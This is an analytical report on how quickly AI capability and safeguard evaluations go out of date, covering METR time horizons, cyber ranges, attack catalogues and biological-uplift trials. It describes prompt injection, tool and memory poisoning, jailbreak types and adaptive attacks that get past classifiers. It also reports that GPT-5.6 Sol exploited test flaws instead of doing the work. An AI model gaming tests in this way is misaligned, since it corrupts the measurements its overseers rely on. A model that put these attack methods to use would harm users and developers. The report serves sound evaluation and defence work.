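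Witkin's criticisms affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. If models can manage only a tenth of the measured length on messy work, and that fraction stays constant, the doubling time and the growth during a delay are unchanged. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more damaging claim that the fraction is shrinking. He compares forecasts built on METR's chart with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the gap widens every month. He reports that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

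Growth looks somewhat faster in OpenAI's own figures, at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's coding agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, which implies that the horizon at a success rate of about 23% more than doubled in seven months. The calculation assumes that the mix of work stayed the same, and OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed what they hand to agents as the models improved. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

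*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried six models on their own everyday tasks. None met the standard the staff would expect of an employee, even though two of the six lead Epoch's overall ranking of models. This is some evidence that a model with a week-long horizon cannot do a week of work in every job. It is weaker evidence about hacking, because a program can often check automatically whether an attack has worked, much as in METR's tasks.

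### When the tasks run out

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, the curve stays above 50% across the range of the data, and any estimate of the horizon is a guess about how the model would do on longer tasks that nobody has built.

METR's suite reached this stage in 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The January version of the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are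 unreliable with that suite.

The uncertainty was already wide before then. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the data couldn't show whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Adding long tasks narrows the interval. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the larger one.

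Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test on some tasks instead of doing the work. Metavert reports the three time horizons METR calculated for the model: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three robust.

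The highest of these figures is about 24 times the lowest. That is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of growth at four months per doubling. A developer comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor could have found a modest improvement or an enormous one, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that found a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly.

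### Cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute similarly tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend. For a test that takes six months to build, the revision alone raises the expected growth in task length from a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. A team that relied on the first estimate would have made its hardest tasks too easy.

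The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks where a model attempts a whole attack instead of a single puzzle. One range requires 32 steps, and a model completed all of them in April 2026. A range is most informative while models can complete only some of the steps, because testers can compare how far each one gets. After a model finishes the range, testers can still measure how often and how cheaply models succeed, but they can't learn from it how much harder an attack the best model could carry out.

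More recently, according to a headline linked from РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), GPT-6 Astra beat the British government's hardest cyber test in five hours. A headline is weak evidence, and a single success would reveal little about how reliably the model can repeat it. Real networks may also have defenders who notice intruders and respond. Even so, a government will probably need a harder test to distinguish Astra's cyber abilities from those of its successors.

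### Time and money for outside testers

Once a test is built, outside testers still need time with the unreleased model, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger are having a hard time* reports that they sometimes get only days. Developers also often cap how many requests testers can send, so testers may be unable to make full use of those days.

A few days is too short for a METR time-horizon evaluation, which METR says typically takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff first use a small set of practice tasks to learn how the model behaves and choose the tools that bring out its ability. They then launch about 1,000 runs on the main set. These should take a day, but equipment fails, some tasks turn out to need fixing, and METR has to start runs again. Software and staff then look for cheating, and several people review each suspicious run before METR calculates a result. A tester with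 three days would have to skip some of this, and skipping the practice stage would tend to make the model look weaker than it is.

METR has also had to leave models out. After the May 2026 update, its chart still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR asks readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. METR is a small nonprofit, with 30 people and mainly philanthropic funding, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The large AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help with testing.

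Long tasks are expensive to run as well as to build. In the study of AI research costs, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model and let each spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. Testing one model on one such task six times, the number of tries METR uses in its main suite, could cost up to $60,000. Most tasks cost far less, but the suite needs some long ones to measure the best models. The most realistic cyber tests have a further expense because they use software flaws that nobody has made public. Axios notes that testers must compete for these flaws with buyers around the world who want them for other purposes.

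Testers can get much deeper access when a developer agrees to it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for a report, published on 5 November 2026, about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the November report, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic also decides whether to grant access, so critics question how far METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

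### Whether testers can plan for growth

Fast growth would be much less of a problem if testers could predict it, and some evidence suggests they can. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

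At those rates, a team that starts a six-month project should expect the best models to score seven or eight points higher when it finishes, depending on which rate it uses. That is about twice the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The overall score can mislead a team that tests one particular skill. On software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a team building a coding test would have to plan around Fable.

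The November report on Anthropic is the best evidence that the steady trend has broken, at least inside one company. On Anthropic's own version of the index, scores for the company's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi says he thinks these internal models rule out the view that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, though he grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for it.

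Pre-deployment tests are run on unreleased models, so a developer's internal models are the relevant ones. If Epoch's trend sped up by the same factor, models would improve by about 13 points during a six-month project instead of seven. Other developers may not have sped up as much, and the redactions make the finding hard to check. Still, a team that plans from public scores alone could be building tests for models that the developer has already surpassed. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which is less time than our hypothetical team needs to build one suite.

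METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, which mainly helps as a research assistant. AI has so far helped test designers less. For the November update to its time horizons, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful. If that continues, AI will shorten the time it takes to build a model more than the time it takes to design a test. AI can already help with other parts of testing, however. For example, METR uses language models to flag runs in which another model may have cheated.

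Forecasts have also tended to be too low. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for the year. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative. Another forecast came from the designers of a suite that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They later tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because Astra had come close to solving the whole suite.

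## How fast new kinds of attack appear

New kinds of attack are harder to count than doublings of the time horizon. Recent counts from public catalogues are as low as zero a year and as high as more than a hundred, depending on which catalogue we read and how we count. We have to decide what counts as new before we can know how quickly safeguard evaluations go out of date.

### Variants, recombinations, principles and surfaces

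Suppose a pupil finds a phrasing that gets full solutions out of the school's AI maths tutor. If a friend changes a few words and it still works, that is a variant. Combining it with a trick the school already knew about is a recombination. A trick that works for a reason no earlier trick relied on is a new principle. If the school then lets the tutor read files in a shared class folder, pupils can influence it without typing anything to it. The folder is a new surface, meaning a new place from which an attacker can reach the model.

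If staff log 400 variants, 30 recombinations, one new principle and two new surfaces in a school year, they could accurately report 433 new attacks, or one if they count only new principles.

The figure is one because only an attack that uses a new principle counts as a new category. But that definition can mislead testers, as prompt injection shows. Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The input can come directly from the user, or indirectly from a web page or document that the model reads. Both forms exploit the same weakness. Language models take in instructions and data together, with no firm separation between them, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*.

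Classifying attacks by principle would therefore put both forms in one category. But a tester who only types into the chat window would miss every indirect attack. For planning tests, it is more useful to count an attack as new if the existing tests could not have revealed it, which includes attacks that apply an old principle through a new surface.

Counts of variants can be much higher. Zhang and colleagues cite researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks who documented 22 techniques that attackers were already using for indirect prompt injection, a category of attack that dates from 2023.

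### What the public catalogues count

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, keeps a list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates the early versions to May 2023, October 2023 and November 2024. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition on 3 August.

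Two is probably the fairest count of the categories added in the November 2024 version, known as the 2025 edition. One is system prompt leakage, the exposure of a developer's hidden instructions. The other covers weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which many applications store documents for a model to search. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* also counts two, but The Cyber Panel (2025), a security blog, counts five. In its announcement, OWASP (2024) uses the word "added" only for system prompt leakage, but it doesn't trace the vector entry to an older one. It presents excessive agency, one of the blog's five, as an expansion of an existing entry.

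Even those two entries may not be new discoveries. Zhang and colleagues date the leaking of hidden prompts to 2022–2023, so it appeared on the list roughly one to two years after researchers learned of it.

The August 2026 edition of OWASP's list kept the same ten categories, reordered eight and renamed one, as Real Python reports. OWASP added new attacks to existing categories instead. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the prompt injection category now covers attacks through images and sound and attacks that persist in a model's memory, and the poisoning category now covers tampering with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Because the list has exactly ten places, OWASP can add a new category only by removing or merging an old one.

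OWASP published a separate list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. So between November 2024 and August 2026 it added either ten categories or none, depending on whether that list counts. Ten overstates how many new kinds of attack appeared, because some of the agent risks overlap with the older list. For example, the older list's "excessive agency" category already covered the harm a model can do when it has too many permissions.

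MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, counts much smaller units, called techniques, in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2021) recorded 30 techniques in October 2021, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) recorded 66 in September 2025, an average gain of about nine a year. By November 2025 the total had reached 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The increase from September to November would have added 108 techniques a year if it had continued at the same pace.

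MITRE adds entries in batches, so the twelvefold jump that autumn probably doesn't mean that attackers were inventing techniques twelve times as fast. Its September release alone added seven techniques and eight narrower sub-techniques, many of them about agents, which it developed with the security company Zenity. MITRE lists no updates between March and October 2024, so an attack discovered that April would have entered the catalogue at least six months later.

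The catalogue may also grow as analysts examine more cases. ATLAS had two techniques for every case study in October 2021 (30 and 15), September 2025 (66 and 33) and November 2025 (84 and 42). The exact match must be partly luck, but we would expect a steady ratio whether analysts added techniques as they worked through cases or attackers' inventions increased both totals.

MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques by April 2026. The project began in 2024, so it helped add at least 19 a year on average. From 2021 to September 2025, the total number of techniques and sub-techniques grew by about 17 a year.

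Researchers who sort attacks into broader groups find that new kinds appear much less often. Zhang and colleagues identify five classes of attack on models and agents, four of which appeared in the three years after the first: direct prompt injection (2022), jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection (2023), attacks through agents' tools (2024), and attacks on systems of several agents (2025).

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers only AI coding agents. It sorts the threats in 142 studies, published from 2021 to August 2026, into 21 kinds. That is an average of at most 3.7 new kinds a year, since researchers may have known about some of them before 2021.

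| Catalogue or study | Period | New entries | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list, 2025 edition | October 2023 – November 2024 | 1 to 5 | 0.9 to 4.6 |
| OWASP list, 2026 edition | November 2024 – August 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| OWASP agent list | First edition, December 2025 | 10 | None (single edition) |
| MITRE ATLAS, techniques | October 2021 – September 2025 | 36 | 9 |
| MITRE ATLAS, techniques | September – November 2025 | 18 | 108 |
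| Zhang and colleagues, classes of attack | 2022 – 2025 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Jha and colleagues, threats to coding agents | 2021 – August 2026 | Up to 21 | Up to 3.7 |

Someone planning safeguard tests can reasonably assume one to four new attack principles or surfaces a year. The higher ATLAS counts are more useful for filling in the tests within each category.

### How new capabilities open new surfaces

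Many of the recent entries describe attacks that became possible only when developers gave models something new to work with. Tools are the clearest case, because an agent that has them can delete files or send money before anyone reviews its actions, while a chatbot without them can only produce harmful text.

In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Ten applications that each use the same hundred tools would need 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 110 with one, because each application and each tool needs a single adapter. According to Zhang and colleagues, there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to models, by December 2025.

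This convenience makes agents harder to test. An MCP server describes its tools in ordinary language that goes straight into the model's context, so a description can influence what the model does. In April 2025 researchers disclosed tool poisoning, a kind of attack that uses these descriptions to manipulate the model. Servers that are safe individually can also become vulnerable when one agent uses them together. Ten thousand servers form about 50 million pairs, and anyone can add another server after the model's release.

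MITRE added the poisoning of an agent's memory to ATLAS in September 2025. As Invicti points out, a malicious instruction in lasting memory can affect every later session that reads it. A tester who starts each session with an empty memory would miss this effect.

Many-shot jailbreaking, which researchers described in 2024, requires a model that can read very long prompts, so testers could not have found it on models that accepted only short ones.

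Communication between agents is the newest attack surface, and the evidence about it is the thinnest. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks that exploited trust between agents succeeded every time. But they rely on a few early studies for this class of attack and describe it as more of a prediction than an established threat.

The danger also depends on how people set up an agent. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy for coding agents and single out two changes as most important for security. At one level the agent begins to run commands instead of only proposing changes, and at the next people stop approving its steps and review only the finished work. The same product can operate at several levels, so a developer might test an agent with a person approving each change while a customer leaves it to work unattended overnight.

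A more capable model may be easier or harder to attack, depending on the type of attack. In one benchmark of indirect prompt injection that Zhang and colleagues cite, vulnerability rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.64. They suggest that models which follow instructions better also follow malicious ones better. On standard safety benchmarks, however, more capable models generally do better. A developer therefore has to test each attack surface again for each model.

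### Fourteen months from deployment to governance

MCP also gives us a dated example of how long the response to a new surface takes. Zhang and colleagues compiled the main events.

| Date | Event | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic launches MCP without authentication, a check on who is connecting | 0 |
| March 2025 | MCP gains authentication | 4 |
| April 2025 | Researchers disclose tool poisoning | 5 |
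| August 2025 | Researchers publish a benchmark for tool poisoning | 9 |
| December 2025 | OWASP publishes its list for agents | 13 |
| January 2026 | Singapore publishes a governance framework for agents | 14 |
| February 2026 | NIST begins an initiative on standards for agents | 15 |

The gap between deployment and governance is 14 months if Singapore's framework counts as the first governance standard for agents. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about elevenfold in that time.

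The four months between the disclosure of tool poisoning and the benchmark matter more to testers. A company that released an agent in June 2025 could have known about the attack for two months but would still have had to write its own test. The authentication MCP gained in March didn't solve the problem, because it checks who is connecting but doesn't check what a tool's description contains.

The fourteen-month gap for agents is short by historical standards. Zhang and colleagues count about six years from the first documented SQL injection, an attack on databases, to OWASP's first general list of web risks. They count seven years from the iPhone to OWASP's list for mobile apps, and four from the 2016 Mirai attack on internet-connected devices to governance of those devices. They argue that the shorter gap for agents could still lead to more harm, because capabilities now grow faster and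 an agent's actions may be irreversible by the time anyone reviews them.

They also warn against reading much into the lengths of these gaps, because there are too few cases to support a predictive theory and the gaps are measured differently. Some end with an industry list and others with a government framework. The SQL injection gap starts with an attack, while the agent gap starts with a product. Measured from the disclosure of tool poisoning to OWASP's agent list, the agent gap shrinks to eight months. If only binding rules count as the endpoint, it was still open when they wrote.

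Their firmer finding is that deployment came first, then defence, then governance. This order is hardly surprising, because people seldom write a standard for something that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI did write its Critical cyber threshold in advance, but it only had to describe a higher level of a known ability. Writing rules against tool poisoning before MCP existed would have required foreseeing how models would read tool descriptions.

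### How much is new and how much does harm

Counting publications would exaggerate the pace of discovery. Jha and colleagues found 1,211 articles in their search and kept 123 for full reading. Following up references brought the total to 142 studies, from which they identified 21 threats in nine classes, or almost seven studies per threat. Many of the 142 studies propose defences or measure known problems, so not all of them claim to have found a new attack.

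Many new attacks also combine old ones. Zhang and colleagues sort jailbreaks into five types: template-based, optimisation-based, multi-turn, multi-modal and encoding-based. Each type overlaps with at least one other, and the researchers note that practical attacks often combine several. Five types make ten possible pairs, so someone could report ten "new" attacks without discovering a new principle.

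Recorded harm does not closely follow how new an attack is or how much experts fear it. According to Invicti, OWASP compared practitioners' votes for its 2026 list with 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

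OWASP says few successful prompt injection attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. Comparing incident rates at companies with strong and weak defences would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking low in the vote and high in the incident record. It often needs no attacker. A model gives a confident wrong answer, and a person or another program acts on it. A developer that spends its whole testing budget on new attacks may therefore miss a more common source of harm.

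The incident record better supports the concern about agents. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and Invicti reports that it was important in both the votes and the incidents. Attacks between agents remain mostly experimental, but there is evidence that giving models more tools and permissions leads to more harm.

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each attack technique as feasible if it worked in research, demonstrated if it worked in a realistic exercise, or realized if an attacker used it in a real incident. A tester with little time could sensibly start with the realized techniques. But testing only those would guarantee a lag, because a technique would have to be used in a real attack before anyone tested for it. That would be a poor rule for biological weapons, where the first incident could be a catastrophe.

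### Fixed lists and adaptive testers

How quickly tests go out of date also depends on how testers work. A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against every model, so it can miss a simple variant of an attack on the list. In an adaptive test, testers study the defence and change their attacks in response, as a real attacker would. Good adaptive testers find many variants and recombinations on their own, so they mainly need others to tell them about new principles and surfaces.

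Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 finding by Nasr and colleagues that adaptive attacks got past most of twelve recently proposed defences more than 90% of the time. They also cite tests of a defence called circuit breakers, which let through about 4% of attacks on a standard benchmark but about 54% of the automated multi-turn attacks that other researchers later tried. In another comparison they cite, people who attacked over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time.

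The last two comparisons don't isolate the effect of adapting, because the attackers also moved from single messages to conversations. They still show that a defence can score well on the attacks in a list and badly on attacks outside it.

As in capability tests, the number of attempts affects the result. Zhang and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that attackers with ten attempts succeed about half the time, so a tester who stops after one can easily record a false pass.

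Adaptive testing takes more skill and time than running a fixed list of attacks, and its results are harder to compare. If one team breaks a model in two days and another fails to break its successor in a week, the successor may be safer or its testers may be less skilled. Fixed lists avoid this problem, and they can show whether an old weakness has returned, so a developer has good reason to use both.

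Even the best adaptive team can't attack a surface that is missing from its test environment. For example, testers who get a model without memory won't find attacks that rely on memory. Developers have one advantage over attackers: they choose when to add memory or tools, so they know about the new surface first and can hold the feature back until someone has tested it. MCP's launch without authentication suggests that they don't always use this advantage.

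Developers can also limit the damage from attacks they haven't thought of. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises them to assume that attackers will eventually get past a model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. Testers can check these restrictions without knowing the attack, by assuming it has succeeded and seeing what the model can reach. For example, if the school's tutor has no access to pupils' marks, no attack can make it reveal them.

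## Testing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse

Developers defend against biological misuse more heavily than most other dangers, so it gives a fair idea of how well testing can keep up with new attacks when companies make an effort. Testers check whether a model gives uplift, meaning that it helps people get further towards a weapon than their other resources would, and whether its safeguards stop people from getting that help.

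### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

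The study randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the study tested uplift, not safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

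The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have almost erased the difference.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. At the rate they saw, they calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

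They therefore also pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. By this estimate, people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have lowered novices' chances or more than doubled them, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely. Other results suggest some benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it finished one task, growing cells, about six days sooner.

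Written tests had suggested a larger effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a novice with a good protocol still has to carry it out. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows what a technique looks like. Models also gave many wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

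It is unclear whether more practice with the models would have helped. Participants who used them more were no more successful at growing cells, but AISI found in its own laboratory studies that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because participants chose how much to use the models, and keen or struggling people may use them more.

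The trial also left out some steps that a real attacker would have to complete. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, so the results don't show whether a model would help with those steps.

### The models changed before the results came out

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available for the last twelve sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session.

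At a doubling time of four months, the time horizon grows fourfold in about eight months. That growth is weak evidence about whether someone can keep cells alive, but we can't assume that the trial's result still holds for newer models. Hong and colleagues caution against using that result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools for biologists make fewer errors and partly because people are getting better at using models.

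Running the same trial on every new model would not fix this. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the results came out six months later. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic alone released Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A developer could run the trial on an early version of each model, but it would still have to delay the release or decide on release without the results.

### When developers could no longer rule out uplift

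Simple tests work well while models are weak. If a model can't answer questions about virology, it won't guide a novice through laboratory work, and the developer can rule out serious uplift in an afternoon. These tests stop being useful once models pass them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports a score of 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts average 0.22. The laboratory trial suggests that a model can beat experts on such questions without helping a novice much. But a high score can't rule out serious uplift, and the evidence that could do so takes months to collect.

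Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 states that the company could not rule out novice uplift at the level that requires its ASL-3 protections, a stronger set of safeguards and security measures, and that it released the model with them. In July 2025, OpenAI also gave a new system its High rating as a precaution.

Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial. The results would not have settled the question even if they had been ready on the day of its release, since the interval ranges from a hindrance to more than a doubling. Treating the threshold as crossed was reasonable, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones. This precaution also means that when Anthropic or OpenAI applies strong protections to a model, we can't infer that anyone has shown the model to be dangerous.

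### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2).

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
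| What the model provides | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | A substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's plan | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and security | Protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers |

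A test for the first threshold can compare novices with and without a model. The second is harder to test, because there are few world-leading specialists to compare against and no known answer to check a novel design against. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline, asking whether the team would have needed the specialist if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, the uplift from each new model would look small because the previous one was already good.

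Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published its assessment of Mythos 5. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". A threshold it added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current threshold covers only models that can replace a scarce specialist.

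Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, yet places it below the threshold. The model might well have crossed a threshold that required only substantial uplift. Anthropic also rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the May revision may account for only part of the change.

The new wording is arguably clearer. Almost any good research tool gives an expert some help, and people can disagree about when that help becomes substantial, but it is easier to tell whether a team still needs to recruit a specialist. However, the threshold now comes later for a team that already has most of the expertise, because a model could make that team much faster without replacing anyone.

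### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might cross the novel-weapons threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

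If specialist knowledge made no difference, two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five by chance. So the result is consistent with Mythos 5 cancelling out the specialists' advantage, but establishing that would take many more teams. All six teams used the model, so the exercise also didn't measure how large the advantage would have been without it.

Other exercises suggested that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic had five teams of three, each with a biologist, plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely proposed anything they considered new and that its first plans were too optimistic. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it anyway. In a chemistry exercise, the comparison group without the model had only three people.

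Anthropic also could not check by experiment whether the biological designs would work. Fully testing a weapon design would mean building the weapon, so testers in this domain have to rely on expert opinion about plans. The laboratory trial showed how much can go wrong in carrying out a plan.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It found evidence on both sides and placed the model near the border. It handled uncertainty differently for known weapons, where it treats a capable model as having crossed the threshold unless there is compelling evidence that it hasn't.

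This made less practical difference than it might seem. Anthropic gave the public version, Fable 5, new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and limited those abilities to vetted users. The policy calls for similar safeguards once a model crosses the threshold, plus advice for policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

Later assessments reached the same two conclusions. In July Anthropic treated Opus 5 as past the known-weapons threshold but below the novel-weapons threshold. In September it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Opus 5.5, also released in September, remained below the novel-weapons threshold but received the broader biology safeguards. The weaker Sonnet 5.5 did not receive them. Anthropic therefore adjusts protections for models between the two thresholds,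 as well as when a model crosses one.

An independent assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold but objects to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on the judgment of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Anthropic had also disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had let outsiders examine other risks.

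The reviewers also found no new automated test for novel weapons since 28 May. Anthropic had released three more capable models, up to and including Mythos 5.1, and judged each of them partly on tests from before the summer. An old test can still be useful if models haven't reached the maximum score, and the reviewers think this was true of at least one of these tests. But they expect the human exercises to become impractical as models improve and the time for testing shrinks.

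### How classifiers work

Developers can no longer rule out uplift, so they depend more on safeguards. A model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a clever prompt can sometimes get it to comply anyway. Classifiers are separate models that monitor the conversation. An input classifier estimates how likely the user's message is to be part of a harmful request. An output classifier makes a similar estimate for the reply, updates it as the main model produces each new piece of text, and can stop the reply partway through.

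The school could add similar filters to its maths tutor. A pupil might invent a sad story that persuades the tutor to give a full solution. An output classifier that checks only whether the reply contains a full solution would be unaffected by the story. The pupil would then need an approach that works on the tutor and also gets past the filters, which is harder than persuading the tutor alone.

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic also describes running slower, more thorough checks for misuse that the real-time filters missed, and using newly discovered jailbreaks to retrain the classifiers. The safeguards can therefore improve between model releases, so a test from the day of release may soon underestimate them.

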